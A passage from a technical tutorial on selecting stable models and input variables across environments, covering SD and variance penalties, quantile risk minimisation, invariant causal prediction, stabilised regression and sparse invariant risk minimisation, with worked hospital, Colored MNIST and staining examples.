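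Including the mean in the score reduces both problems. B scores higher than A once w exceeds 0.24, and C always scores lower than B because its mean and minimum are both lower. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) used this rule to choose training settings, first with w = 0.5 and later with w = 0.25. In the hospital example, B still beats A at w = 0.25, but only by 0.8025 to 0.80.

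A floor above 0.55 excludes C, but a floor above 0.81 leaves only A. The rule ignores the averages of candidates that pass the floor, so it can accept a much lower average for a slightly smaller SD. With a floor of 0.65, for example, it would choose a fourth feature with an average of 0.70 and an SD of 0.020 over B, lowering the average AUROC by 0.11 to reduce the SD by about 0.002. The SD penalty would not rank that feature first at any λ, because as λ increases, C overtakes B long before this feature does.

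Zaveri's later rule avoids this by using the average twice. It keeps the 16 best of 64 configurations by pooled validation, then takes the one with the highest mean minus one SD in leave-one-environment-out validation. The shortlist removes candidates like C, and the mean still counts in the final ranking. (On two further benchmarks this rule did not reliably beat pooled validation alone.)

Zaveri computes the mean minus the SD separately for each training seed and then averages the results, so the score penalises a configuration for variation between seeds as well as between environments. Suppose a configuration scores 0.82 and 0.78 in two environments with one seed, and 0.78 and 0.82 with another. Averaging over seeds first would give 0.80 in both environments and an SD of zero, but the SD within each seed is 0.02.

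Developers can also treat the average and the spread as separate criteria. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* first states its problem as minimising the mean loss and the variance together, and only later combines them in a weighted sum. With separate criteria, developers can remove any candidate that is worse than another on both. This removes none in the hospital example, because each step from A to B to C improves the spread but lowers average performance. Developers still have to decide how much average performance to give up for a smaller spread.

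### Units

If the developers write AUROC as 95 instead of 0.95, every mean and SD becomes 100 times larger, so the crossings under the SD penalty stay at 0.43 and 17. Variances become 10,000 times larger, so the crossings under the variance penalty fall by a factor of 100, to about 0.027 and 5.8. With λ = 1, the variance penalty ranks A first when AUROC is written as a fraction and B first when it is written as a percentage. A variance weight therefore can't be interpreted unless the report gives the units of the score. Changing the base of the logarithm in log loss has a similar but smaller effect.

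Conventions also differ between papers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds the variance penalty to the sum of the risks instead of their mean. Its weight, β, therefore equals λ times the number of environments, so a β copied from a study with two environments gives a weaker penalty in a study with ten. The choice of SD also matters a little. With the sample SD instead of the population SD, B overtakes A at 0.37 and C overtakes B at 14.7.

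Besides having different units, the two penalties treat large and small spreads differently. The term λs² equals (λs) × s, so a variance penalty acts like an SD penalty whose weight grows with the candidate's own spread. At a variance weight of 10, the equivalent SD weight is 1.4 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.07 for C. The variance penalty therefore penalizes large spreads heavily and small ones hardly at all. This gives developers more room for error in choosing the weight, because the largest variance weight that keeps B first is over 200 times the smallest, compared with 40 times for the SD penalty. However, a variance weight has no fixed interpretation, whereas an SD weight has two useful ones.

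### Candidates that are stable and useless

A low spread doesn't mean that a candidate is informative. A model that gives every patient the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 in every hospital and a spread of zero. If we add this model to the example, under the SD penalty it overtakes C at a λ of about 7 and B at about 14, so C never ranks first. Under the variance penalty, C ranks first for λ from 578 to 1,000, and the constant model ranks first above that.

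Other metrics have the same weakness. With two classes, a model that always predicts the same class has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 in every environment, and a model that always predicts a probability of one half has the same log loss in every environment. Plain accuracy is a partial exception, because the accuracy of a constant guess equals the share of cases in the guessed class, which may differ between hospitals.

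Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) showed in *Risk Variance Penalization* that training only for equal performance across environments can fail to find the stable feature. They trained networks on two Colored MNIST environments with an objective that pushed the loss towards the same value in both, and raised that value from 0.5 to 5,000 during training. They then repeated the experiment with half of all labels flipped, so that the digit carried no information about the label. The best accuracy in each test environment was almost the same in both versions, so the networks had ignored the digit even when it was useful. One network predicted the label from the colour, and another predicted the opposite label. In a penalised score, only the average can distinguish a useful stable candidate from a useless one.

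The danger is greatest when λ is very large or no candidate is good, and it is also greater when the measured spreads are mostly noise. With a few hundred patients per hospital, sampling error alone could produce SDs like those of B and C. A rule that multiplies the difference between those SDs by 17 would then rank B and C by chance.

### λ as a limit on reweighting

Xie and colleagues interpret the SD-penalized score, mean minus λ times SD, as the worst weighted average of the results when the weights may move only a limited distance from equal. They state this for losses, and the version for scores follows.

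Give environment e the weight qₑ, with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights would all be 1/k. Any weighted average can then be split into the plain mean and a remainder:

Σ qₑaₑ = ā + Σ (qₑ − 1/k)(aₑ − ā).

The split works because the differences qₑ − 1/k add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products Σ uₑvₑ is never below −√(Σuₑ²) × √(Σvₑ²). Here vₑ is aₑ − ā, and √(Σ(aₑ − ā)²) is √k × s by the definition of the SD. Now limit how far the weights may move:

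Σ (qₑ − 1/k)² ≤ λ²/k.

The remainder cannot be lower than −(λ/√k) × (√k × s), which is −λs, so no permitted weighted average is below ā − λs. One choice of weights reaches this limit exactly:

qₑ = 1/k − λ(aₑ − ā)/(ks).

It shifts weight from environments where the candidate does well to those where it does badly. For feature A at λ = 1, the weights on the four hospitals are 0.09, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.68, and the weighted average is 0.721, the same as in the table of rules. For accuracy or loss, this average equals the candidate's score on a mixture of patients in those proportions. That equality need not hold for AUROC, which compares pairs of patients, but the ranking works in the same way.

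For feature B at λ = 1, the weights are 0.14, 0.36, −0.09 and 0.59. The negative weight falls on hospital 3, where B does best. A real mixture of patients cannot include a negative share from one hospital, so the score is now an extrapolation. It estimates how B would do if hospitals differed from hospital 3 by more than any of the four does. Xie and colleagues allow such weights deliberately, because shifts after deployment may be larger than those already observed. However, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that the extrapolated population may not exist, because some of its probabilities may be negative.

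When λ is at most 1/√(k − 1), no weight can be negative, and a candidate that is better in every environment always gets the higher score. This limit is 1 for two environments, 0.58 for four and 0.33 for ten. Above it, a candidate that is better in every environment can get the lower score.

The mixture of mean and minimum is likewise the worst weighted average when each of the k environments must keep a weight of at least (1 − w)/k. With w between 0 and 1, it never extrapolates, and at w = 1 all the weight can go to the worst environment.

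### Extrapolation on Colored MNIST

With two environments, the SD is half the difference between the two scores. Subtracting one SD from the mean gives the lower score, so λ = 1 is the same as the worst-environment rule. This penalty is too small for Colored MNIST, where colour still beats shape by 0.80 to 0.75 because it is better than shape even in its worse training environment.

Shape wins only when λ is above 2. At λ = 2, the colour rule's accuracy has a weight of 1.5 in the environment where it is 0.80 and −0.5 in the environment where it is 0.90, which gives a score of 1.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75. This is the accuracy the colour rule would have if colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Extrapolating further makes good sense here because it leads to real environments, such as the test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time. That environment corresponds to λ = 15,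 with weights of 8 and −7.

The mixture rule can't rank shape first at any setting between 0 and 1, and neither can the worst-environment rule. A floor of 0.75 or lower would rank shape first, but a developer who had seen only the training results might well have set it at 0.80. The variance penalty needs a weight above 40 to do so when accuracy is expressed as a fraction. A rule that looks cautious can therefore still choose the shortcut if the shortcut beats the stable feature in every available environment.

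### λ as a probability

The other interpretation concerns a single new environment. Suppose that the environments are random draws from a population in which the candidate's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, states that for any λ above zero

P(new score ≤ μ − λσ) ≤ 1/(1 + λ²).

For a distribution of any shape, the chance of a result two or more SDs below the mean (λ = 2) is at most 20%. It is exactly 20% when 20% of environments are two SDs below the mean and the other 80% are half an SD above it. Feature A has roughly this pattern, with several good results and one very bad one, so the weakness of the guarantee is a practical concern.

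If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance is much lower. But Cantelli's inequality and the usual normal formula both require the true mean and SD, and four hospitals give only rough estimates. For normally distributed scores, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom accounts for that uncertainty exactly. The last column of the next table uses it, with the population SD of the four results.

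| λ | Any distribution, true mean and SD known | Normal, true mean and SD known | Normal, estimated from four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | at most 84% | 33% | 38% |
| 1 | at most 50% | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | at most 20% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 3 | at most 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

With λ = 3, treating the estimated mean and SD as exact implies that one new hospital in 740 will have a result worse than the score. The correct figure is about one in 20. Even that is optimistic for the top-ranked candidate, because its high score is partly due to luck.

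The worst-environment rule also gives an upper limit on the chance that a new environment will score below the worst one observed, whatever the shape of the distribution. If four observed hospitals and a new one are random draws from the same population, each of the five is equally likely to be the worst, so the new one has at most a one in five chance of scoring below the other four. For k observed hospitals, the limit is 1/(k + 1). It holds for a candidate chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it ranked best on those hospitals.

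These probabilities assume that the new environment comes from the same population as the old ones. Colored MNIST is designed to break that assumption. The colour rule's test result is 15 training SDs below the training mean, which would have a probability of less than half a per cent under Cantelli's inequality if the assumption held. Developers can choose λ by probability if they expect ordinary variation between hospitals. If they fear a reversal like the one in Colored MNIST, they need the extrapolation argument instead, and probably a larger λ.

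### Quantile risk minimisation

A developer can also choose the probability directly and let it determine the penalty. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for training. The α-quantile of a model's risk is the level that the risk does not exceed in a share α of environments. Quantile risk minimisation selects the model with the lowest α-quantile. Setting α to 0.5 targets the median environment, and setting it to 1 targets the worst possible one. In finance, the same quantity is called "value at risk".

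If the risks follow a normal distribution, the α-quantile is

mean + Φ⁻¹(α) × SD,

where Φ⁻¹(α) is the number of SDs above the mean that covers a share α of a normal distribution. It is 1.28 for α = 0.90 and 1.96 for α = 0.975. This is the SD penalty with λ = Φ⁻¹(α), and Eastwood and colleagues use the sample SD. They also derive the equivalent weight for a variance penalty on the sum of the risks, which is k × Φ⁻¹(α)/SD. Since it contains the model's own SD, one variance weight stands for a different α for every model.

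In the hospital example, with signs reversed because higher AUROC is better, B beats A when α is above about 0.65. C would beat B only if the developers required a failure rate below 10⁻⁴⁸. Nobody would ask for that, so stating the penalty as a probability makes it clear that C should be ruled out, which is not clear from a λ of 17 alone.

The normal distribution describes feature A poorly, though. At α = 0.90 the formula implies that 90% of hospitals will be above 0.65, but one of the four observed hospitals is at 0.62. Eastwood and colleagues therefore usually replace the normal distribution with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each observed risk and adds the curves together. This estimate still extrapolates, because its tail extends beyond the worst observed result. With one of their standard rules for the width of the curves, the level for A falls from 0.65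 to 0.58, and the level for B from 0.78 to 0.77. With only four environments, the width of the curves largely determines the tail, so the result depends more on the rule than on the data.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on photographs from camera traps, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the risk over the test cameras.

| Training | Mean risk | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
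|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The model trained for the 90% quantile had the lowest 90% quantile, and the one trained for 99% had the best result on its worst camera. However, the model trained with α = 0.75 did worse than average-loss training on the worst camera. Surprisingly, the stricter models also had a lower mean risk. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or harder than the training cameras. On a second benchmark, which used molecules, average-loss training had the lowest mean risk, 0.051 against 0.053 for α = 0.99, but its worst risk was more than twice as high.

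On Colored MNIST, their method reached 71.4% accuracy in the test environment when applied after a period of average-loss training, close to the 72.1% of a network given only grey images. A method that minimises the loss in the worse training environment reached 29.0%, barely above the 27.9% of average-loss training. This low accuracy fits the calculation above, in which λ = 1 still favours colour.

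α is a real probability only if future environments are drawn at random from the same population as the training environments. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. To meet the condition, they suggest picking 100 US hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training with the desired α and then deploying in all US hospitals. A project with four hospitals that happened to agree to share records can still use α to choose how cautious to be, but has no basis for quoting it as a success rate.

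### Setting λ without untouched environments

Ideally, developers would try several values of λ and compare the top-ranked candidate from each in environments not used for the ranking. Most have too few environments for that, or want to save the unused ones for a final test, but they can still choose λ sensibly.

The simplest way to choose λ is to decide how much average performance to give up for a smaller spread. Under the SD penalty, λ = 1 means accepting a loss of up to one point of average AUROC for each point of SD removed. A hospital chain that can replace a failing model within a week might choose a smaller λ, and a manufacturer whose device will run unattended for years might choose a larger one. SDs are hard to picture, so it can help to start from a tolerable failure rate and find the corresponding λ in a table like the one above.

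Developers can also choose λ from the largest spread they would accept. They first add a constant guess to the candidates, with an AUROC of 0.5 and no spread. The winner must then score at least 0.5, so its SD is at most (mean − 0.5)/λ. Eastwood and colleagues use the same step to prove that the spread shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. If no candidate has a mean above 0.86, then λ = 7.2 guarantees that the winner's measured SD is at most 0.36/7.2 = 0.05. The guarantee is conservative, since B, with an SD of 0.022, already wins at λ = 0.43. If the constant guess wins, either λ is too large or the other candidates are no good.

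Xie and colleagues derive a value from the number of environments, k:

λ = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ)/√k.

With this λ, the mean loss plus λ times the SD exceeds the true average loss over the whole population of environments with a probability that approaches 1 − γ as k grows. For three environments and γ = 0.025, λ is 1.96/√3, or about 1.13. The rule guards against underestimating the average loss over many future environments, but gives little information about the loss in any one of them. As k grows, λ shrinks towards zero because the average is known more precisely, but individual environments still differ as much as before. The rule would suit a company that deploys one model in hundreds of hospitals and cares about the total number of errors, but not a single hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

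The rule also relies on a large-sample approximation that is unjustified with only three environments. If the losses are normally distributed, the correct λ for three environments is about 3.0. Xie and colleagues tested the rule's value, 1.13, on the image benchmark PACS, and the results differed by less than two percentage points from those at λ = 1 and λ = 10. Repeated runs varied by about as much, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.4 points, and each figure was the best test accuracy seen at any point in training. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the rule's value to another moderate one.

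Another option is to choose λ by nested validation. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2026), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, do this for a penalty on a different kind of instability, which is how much a model's losses change when one fold, or random portion, of the training data is left out. For each value of λ, they hold out one fold, choose settings on the other folds with the penalised score and measure the error on the held-out fold. They repeat this for every fold and keep the λ with the lowest average error. Over 13 datasets, the procedure lowered test error by an average of 4% for sparse linear regression and 2% for decision trees, but made no difference to XGBoost, which combines many trees. For sparse regression, it also brought the validation error closer to the test error. The validation error was 0.9% lower than the test error on average, compared with 21.8% lower under ordinary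 cross-validation.

To choose λ by nested validation, developers would hold out whole environments instead of random folds. The difficulty is that this can favor no penalty at all, as it does in the hospital example. When hospital 1, 2 or 3 is held out and the models are ranked on the other three, λ = 0 selects A, which scores 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94 in the respective held-out hospitals. λ = 1 selects B, which scores 0.82, 0.80 and 0.84. When hospital 4 is held out, A has a higher mean and a smaller SD than B in the other three, so both values of λ select A, which scores 0.62. The held-out scores average 0.86 for λ = 0 and 0.77 for λ = 1, so nested validation would choose λ = 0.

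This happens because hospital 4 is the only evidence that A can fail. It can't be used for both the ranking and the test, so when it is the test, the ranking includes no evidence against A. This procedure can show a benefit from the penalty only if the same weakness appears in at least two environments. Judging λ by the worst held-out result wouldn't help, since that is 0.62 in both cases. Nested validation is therefore reasonable with dozens of environments, but with four or five it will tend to select too small a λ whenever failures are rare.

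Whatever method developers use to choose λ, it helps to calculate the crossings, the values at which candidates swap ranks, before settling on an exact value. B ranks first for every λ from 0.43 to 17, so developers would select it whether they set λ to 1 or 3. If the winner changes between 0.9 and 1.1, the data do not clearly favour either candidate, and the developers should say so. They should also fix λ before looking at the untouched environments, as Zaveri did.

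### Unusually good results

A result above the mean raises the SD as much as one equally far below it. Suppose feature B improves in hospital 3 from 0.84 to 0.90 and stays the same elsewhere. Its mean rises from 0.81 to 0.825, but its SD doubles to 0.046, and at λ = 1 its score falls from 0.788 to 0.779. The improved feature would rank below the original even though it performs at least as well in every hospital.

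A small improvement in environment e changes the score by qₑ times the improvement, where qₑ is that environment's weight in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. The score therefore falls if qₑ is negative, and B's weight on hospital 3 is −0.09 at λ = 1. No weight is negative when λ is at most 1/√(k − 1), which is about 0.58 for four hospitals. For λ between 0.43 and 0.58, B beats A and no improvement lowers a score.

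A second remedy is to count only shortfalls. The lower semideviation replaces every deviation above the mean with zero before squaring and averaging. At λ = 1, the improved feature correctly scores higher than the original, 0.799 to 0.794. With this measure, an improvement can lower the score only if λ exceeds 1, regardless of the number of environments.

Penalising unusually good results is sometimes useful, however. A feature that does far better in one hospital than in the others may depend on something peculiar to that hospital, such as a mark that staff add to the scans of ill patients. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's accuracy of 0.90 in one environment is part of the evidence against it. The semideviation ignores this high result, so shape overtakes colour only at λ of about 2.8 instead of 2. Counting only shortfalls makes more sense for estimating how badly a model might do for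 its users, but surprisingly good results are as suspicious as bad ones when looking for features whose relation to the label changes.

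## Selecting input variables and sets of variables

In a table of patient records, each candidate variable is a column. A variable's stability depends on which other variables the model can use, so scoring each column separately with the rules above and keeping the best ones can badly mislead developers.

### Why single variables mislead

Suppose Y is the extent of disease in a tissue sample. X₁ is the darkness of the sample under a microscope, which depends on both the disease and the strength of the stain, S. X₂ is the darkness of a blank patch on the same slide, which depends only on the stain:

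- X₁ = Y + S
- X₂ = S

All means are zero, and Y has a variance of 1 everywhere. S is independent of Y, with a variance of 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y in each hospital and its expected squared error.

| Variables | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 X₁ | 0.2 X₁ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
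| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₁ − X₂ | X₁ − X₂ | 0 | 0 |

X₁ alone is unstable, because its best slope changes from 0.5 in one hospital to 0.2 in the other. X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y, although its error is the same in both hospitals. Yet X₁ − X₂ equals Y exactly in both. Developers who dropped X₁ as unstable and X₂ as uninformative would have no input variables left. Given enough data, the test that Jang and colleagues applied to each input variable in the perovskite study would also discard X₁.

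These hospitals differ only in their mix of inputs. The relation of Y to X₁ and X₂ together is the same at each hospital, so a model that uses both variables is subject only to covariate shift, which does not harm it. For a model that uses only X₁, the same difference in staining is concept shift, because the relation of Y to X₁ alone changes between hospitals.

Adding a variable can also make a stable set unstable. Suppose that S has the same variance everywhere, but the reading of the blank patch includes an offset m that differs between hospitals, so X₂ = S + m. X₁ alone is now stable, and X₂ alone is still unrelated to Y. Together they give Y = X₁ − X₂ + m, so a rule fitted where m is 0 will be wrong by 1 in every prediction where m is 1. Pfister and colleagues note more generally that two sets of variables can each be stable while their union is not.

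Developers therefore have to score sets, of which there are 1,024 for ten variables and about a million for twenty.

### Invariant causal prediction

The procedure that Peters and colleagues proposed, invariant causal prediction, goes through the sets as follows:

1. Take a set of variables, starting with the empty set, for which the model simply predicts the average of Y.
2. Fit a regression of Y on that set, using the data from all environments together.
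3. Test whether the errors look alike everywhere, for example whether they have the same mean and variance in each environment. Reject the set if the p-value is below 0.05.
4. Repeat this for every set.
5. Return the variables that belong to every accepted set.

If the relation between Y and its direct causes is the same in every environment, the test accepts the set of direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. When the test accepts this set, the intersection contains only direct causes. The chance of naming any false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many sets the procedure tests, because only the test of the set of direct causes has to be correct. The argument assumes that the data include all of Y's direct causes and that the environments affect Y only through them.

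An example from Pfister and colleagues shows what the procedure returns. X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂ and X₃. Each of the four variables has its own random noise of variance 1, and the environments add a shift I to X₂:

- Y = X₁ + noise
- X₂ = Y + I + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise

With enough data, the test accepts exactly the sets that leave out X₂. The next table shows the errors of a rule fitted to data where I is 0.

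| Set | Accepted | Squared error where I = 0 | Squared error where I = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| X₁ | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₃ | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| X₁, X₃ | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₂ | no | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| X₁, X₂ | no | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| X₂, X₃ | no | 0.40 | 1.84 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | no | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The test accepts the empty set, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty and the procedure returns no variables, even though X₁ causes Y. The empty set passes because the environments never change X₁, so Y has the same distribution in all of them. If some environment also shifted X₁, the test would reject the empty set and {X₃}. The accepted sets would then be {X₁} and {X₁, X₃}, and the procedure would return their intersection, X₁.

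The result is often short or empty for several other reasons. If two columns record nearly the same quantity, such as blood pressure from two devices, sets with either column may pass, and the intersection then contains neither. With few examples, the test has little power and accepts sets it should reject, and every extra accepted set can only shorten the list. With a great deal of data, the test may reject every set because of a slightly curved relation, a missing cause or a small difference in how hospitals assign labels.

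An empty result is often correct if the goal is to find causes. In the staining example, the procedure accepts the empty set, X₂ alone and the pair, so it returns no variables, and neither variable causes disease. But the developers wanted a prediction, and the pair would have predicted disease perfectly.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no decisions with a probability distribution over possible sets of invariant variables. This distribution concentrates on the true set faster when the environments differ more. The paper uses an approximation when there are many variables, and it reports better accuracy and speed than existing methods on simulated and real data.

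No fast alternative to exhaustive search can work in every case if a common computational assumption holds. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) constructs problems in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction in the data from a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that did the same with as many examples would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that the paper assumes is hard. Practical methods therefore search only some of the sets or make stronger assumptions about the data.

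### Stabilised regression

For prediction, the accepted set with the lowest error is a better choice than the intersection of the accepted sets. In the table, that set is the pair X₁, X₃, which has half the error of X₁ alone, even though X₃ is an effect of Y. Pfister and colleagues call such a set the "stable blanket", the smallest set that holds all the information about Y that the environments leave unchanged. It always includes the direct causes of Y, and it may include effects that the environments do not alter, along with other causes of those effects. In the staining example, it contains both X₁ and X₂.

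Stabilised regression, their method for approximating this set, has four steps:

1. Screen the variables down to a manageable number, then draw random sets from those that remain. Trying every set becomes infeasible beyond about 15 variables.
2. Fit a regression for each set and test whether the relation is the same in every environment. The p-value is the set's stability score. Discard sets that score below a threshold, such as 0.01.
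3. Find the stable set with the lowest prediction error. Resample the data to see how much that error varies by chance, and keep the other stable sets whose errors fall within this range.
4. Average the predictions of all the sets kept, with equal weights.

Accuracy and stability therefore have separate thresholds, and there is no λ for trading one off against the other. Averaging helps because the test often can't clearly identify which sets are stable, so a single choice might be a poor one by chance.

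Pfister and colleagues also use the method to plot how stable each variable is. They run it once with the stability test and once without, and measure a variable's importance in each run by the average size of its coefficient in the sets kept. A variable counts as stable if it matters in the run with the test, and as unstable if it matters more in the run without it. They repeat everything on many random subsamples and plot how often each variable counts as stable (vertical axis) and as unstable (horizontal axis). Variables at the top left predict Y in the same way in every environment, while those at the bottom right predict it differently across environments. Variables at the top right are useful predictors, but the environments differ too little to show whether they are stable.

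### Results in simulations and in mice

Pfister and colleagues tested predictions on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 11 variables including the response. Each dataset had five training environments and ten test environments of 250 examples. The random shifts were between −1 and 1 in training and between −10 and 10 in testing.

In 542 datasets, the shifts did not disturb any variable that a good predictor would use, and nearly all methods performed similarly. In the other 458, stabilised regression did better than instrumental-variable regression, the only competitor designed to withstand shifts of any size. Stabilised regression still had substantially higher errors there than in the first 542, partly because it sometimes failed to tell stable sets from unstable ones. A second simulation, with 1,001 variables and 100 examples per environment, showed the same pattern, with a larger advantage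 over instrumental-variable regression.

Ordinary regression also gives little weight to an unstable variable if the training environments differ enough. When it uses only X₁ and X₂ in the example above, the coefficient of X₂ is 1/(2 + V), where V is the variance of the shift I across the training environments. The coefficient is 0.5 when V is 0, 0.33 when V is 1, and 0.01 when V is 98. A stability test is therefore most useful when the shifts in training are weaker than later shifts, but weak shifts are also the hardest for the test to detect.

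Pfister and colleagues used measurements of 3,939 proteins in liver samples from 315 mice, 150 on a high-fat diet and 165 on a low-fat one. The response was the protein level of *Hmgcs1*, a known cholesterol gene. The data included 15 other genes known to belong to the same pathway, and many of the genes the method selected were among these or came from a neighbouring pathway.

Pfister and colleagues repeated the analysis for seven pathways, taking each known gene in turn as the response and counting how many of the other known genes each method ranked ahead of its first ten false positives. Stabilised regression clearly beat the other methods on gene-activity data for the ribosome pathway. In most other cases it matched them or beat them by a smaller margin. On protein data, ranking genes by plain correlation also often worked very well.

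This experiment measures how well the method finds related genes, not how well it predicts in new conditions. It included only two diets, too few to hold one out for testing predictions, so the evidence on prediction comes from simulations that satisfy the method's assumptions.

The method also tried only a small fraction of the possible sets. It first kept about 50 variables by their correlation with the response, then drew 5,000 of the roughly 18 million sets of up to six variables. Screening by correlation scores variables one at a time, so it would probably discard X₂ in the staining example before the method tried the pair. Pfister and colleagues also suggest screening with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The lasso avoids this problem because it fits all the variables together.

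### A variance penalty over sets of variables

Malarkkan and colleagues, in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, replace the test with a variance penalty on the mean loss, setting λ to 0.1. To avoid going through the sets one by one, they give every variable a weight between 0 and 1 and search over the weights:

1. Collect 500 plausible sets of weights from simpler selection methods, favouring variables that look invariant.
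2. Train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on this collection. It then indicates how to change any weights to make them more like the plausible ones.
3. Start from random weights and change them in small steps that combine this direction with the one that lowers the penalised loss, adding a little noise each time. Run ten such chains of 100 steps.
4. Take the k variables with the largest weights in each chain, and select the k that appear most often.

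They compared this sampling method with several others on 12 tabular datasets, training the same simple kind of model on the variables each method selected. The table gives macro F1 for the six classification datasets. Greedy selection adds one variable at a time, choosing whichever most improves validation performance. Direct minimisation applies gradient steps to the penalised loss without the diffusion model or the sampling.

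| Dataset | Greedy selection | Direct minimisation | Invariant causal prediction | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| Pima Indian | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| Spam Base | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.915 |
| UCI Credit Card | 0.742 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.762 |
| Ionosphere | 0.842 | 0.830 | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| Activity | 0.828 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.984 |

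On all 12 datasets, six of them regression datasets, sampling did best and direct minimisation did worse than greedy selection. Malarkkan and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient steps getting stuck in the many poor local solutions. A stability objective can therefore make the selection worse if it is minimised poorly.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Sampling beat the next best method by one to three points of F1 on four of the classification datasets, and it lowered the squared error by 6% to 8% on the regression datasets. But it gained 14 points on Ionosphere and 15 on Activity, removing nine tenths of the shortfall from a perfect score. The paper does not explain why, and it is hard to see why a better choice of columns would help so much more on these two datasets. Some reported figures also disagree. The method's F1 on UCI Credit Card is 0.762 in the main comparison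 but 0.725 in the ablation, where Malarkkan and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes.

The variance penalty's contribution is also unclear. If a candidate has log losses of 0.40 and 0.60 in two environments, the variance is 0.01 and the penalty is only 0.001, compared with a mean loss of 0.50. The ablation removed the diffusion model, the sampling and the causal guidance in turn, but not the penalty. The standard deviations (SDs) across test environments also improved less than the averages. On UCI Credit Card, the SD was 0.051 for sampling and 0.045 for invariant causal prediction. On one regression dataset, three of the four methods had SDs between 2.06 and 2.08.

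The environments also limit the conclusions. Malarkkan and colleagues created the environments by splitting the data by an attribute or transforming groups of variables, so that the inputs changed but the prediction task stayed the same. Such shifts can still make a badly chosen set of variables unstable, as the staining example shows, but they do not test the method against a shortcut whose relation to the label reverses.

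The method might well miss such a reversal, because it scores a set of variables by fitting a separate predictor in each environment. Suppose a variable raises the risk of default in one region and lowers it by the same amount in another. Each region's predictor learns the effect in that region, so both losses are low and the spread between them is zero. But the final model trains on the pooled data, where the two effects cancel out.

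### Sparse invariant risk minimisation

Using one set of coefficients for all environments exposes a reversal of this kind. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(v) + ρ Σₑ ‖∇Rₑ(v)‖², with at most s non-zero coefficients in v.

Here v is the vector of coefficients of a linear model and Rₑ is the model's risk in environment e. The gradient ∇Rₑ(v) is zero when no small change to the coefficients would improve predictions in that environment. The penalty, which comes from the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, is therefore large when the best coefficients differ between environments.

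In the staining example, the best single coefficient for X₁ alone across both hospitals is about 0.29. The best coefficient is 0.5 in hospital A and 0.2 in hospital B, so the gradients at 0.29 are about −0.86 and 0.86, and the penalty is positive. For the pair, the coefficients 1 and −1 are best in both hospitals, so the penalty is zero.

The limit on the number of nonzero coefficients is essential when variables outnumber examples. A linear model can then usually fit every training example exactly, which makes all the gradients zero, so the penalty no longer separates stable variables from unstable ones. Du and Banerjee enforce the limit with iterative hard thresholding, which keeps the s largest coefficients after each gradient step and sets the rest to zero.

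They prove two kinds of result for data in which some variables determine the label in a fixed linear way, others are effects of the label with noise that differs between environments, and the rest are random. First, an exhaustive search over sets of the right size finds exactly the stable variables, with high probability. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of stable variables but only logarithmically with the total number of variables, so going from a thousand variables to a million roughly doubles it. Second, the fast algorithm finds coefficients close to those of the best stable model.

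These guarantees do not contradict the hardness result above, because they require much stronger assumptions. In particular, the noise in every unstable variable must differ between environments, and the data must contain no pairs like X₁ and X₂, where one variable cancels the noise in the other.

The experiments used images and applied the limit to the last layer of a neural network. In one dataset, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and only the photograph reliably predicts the label. The other dataset has digits in ten colours. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

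| Method | Digit and photograph | Ten-colour digits |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 44.9 | 28.3 |
| Average-loss training with thresholding | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.9 | 58.9 |
| The same with an earlier pruning method | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| The same with thresholding | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| Training without the shortcut | 77.9 | 71.4 |

Thresholding made almost no difference to average-loss training, so having fewer coefficients does not by itself remove a shortcut. Thresholding added 9.5 and 4 points when combined with the invariance penalty. The earlier pruning method did slightly better on the coloured digits, but it increased training time on the photographs by 23%, compared with 4% for thresholding.

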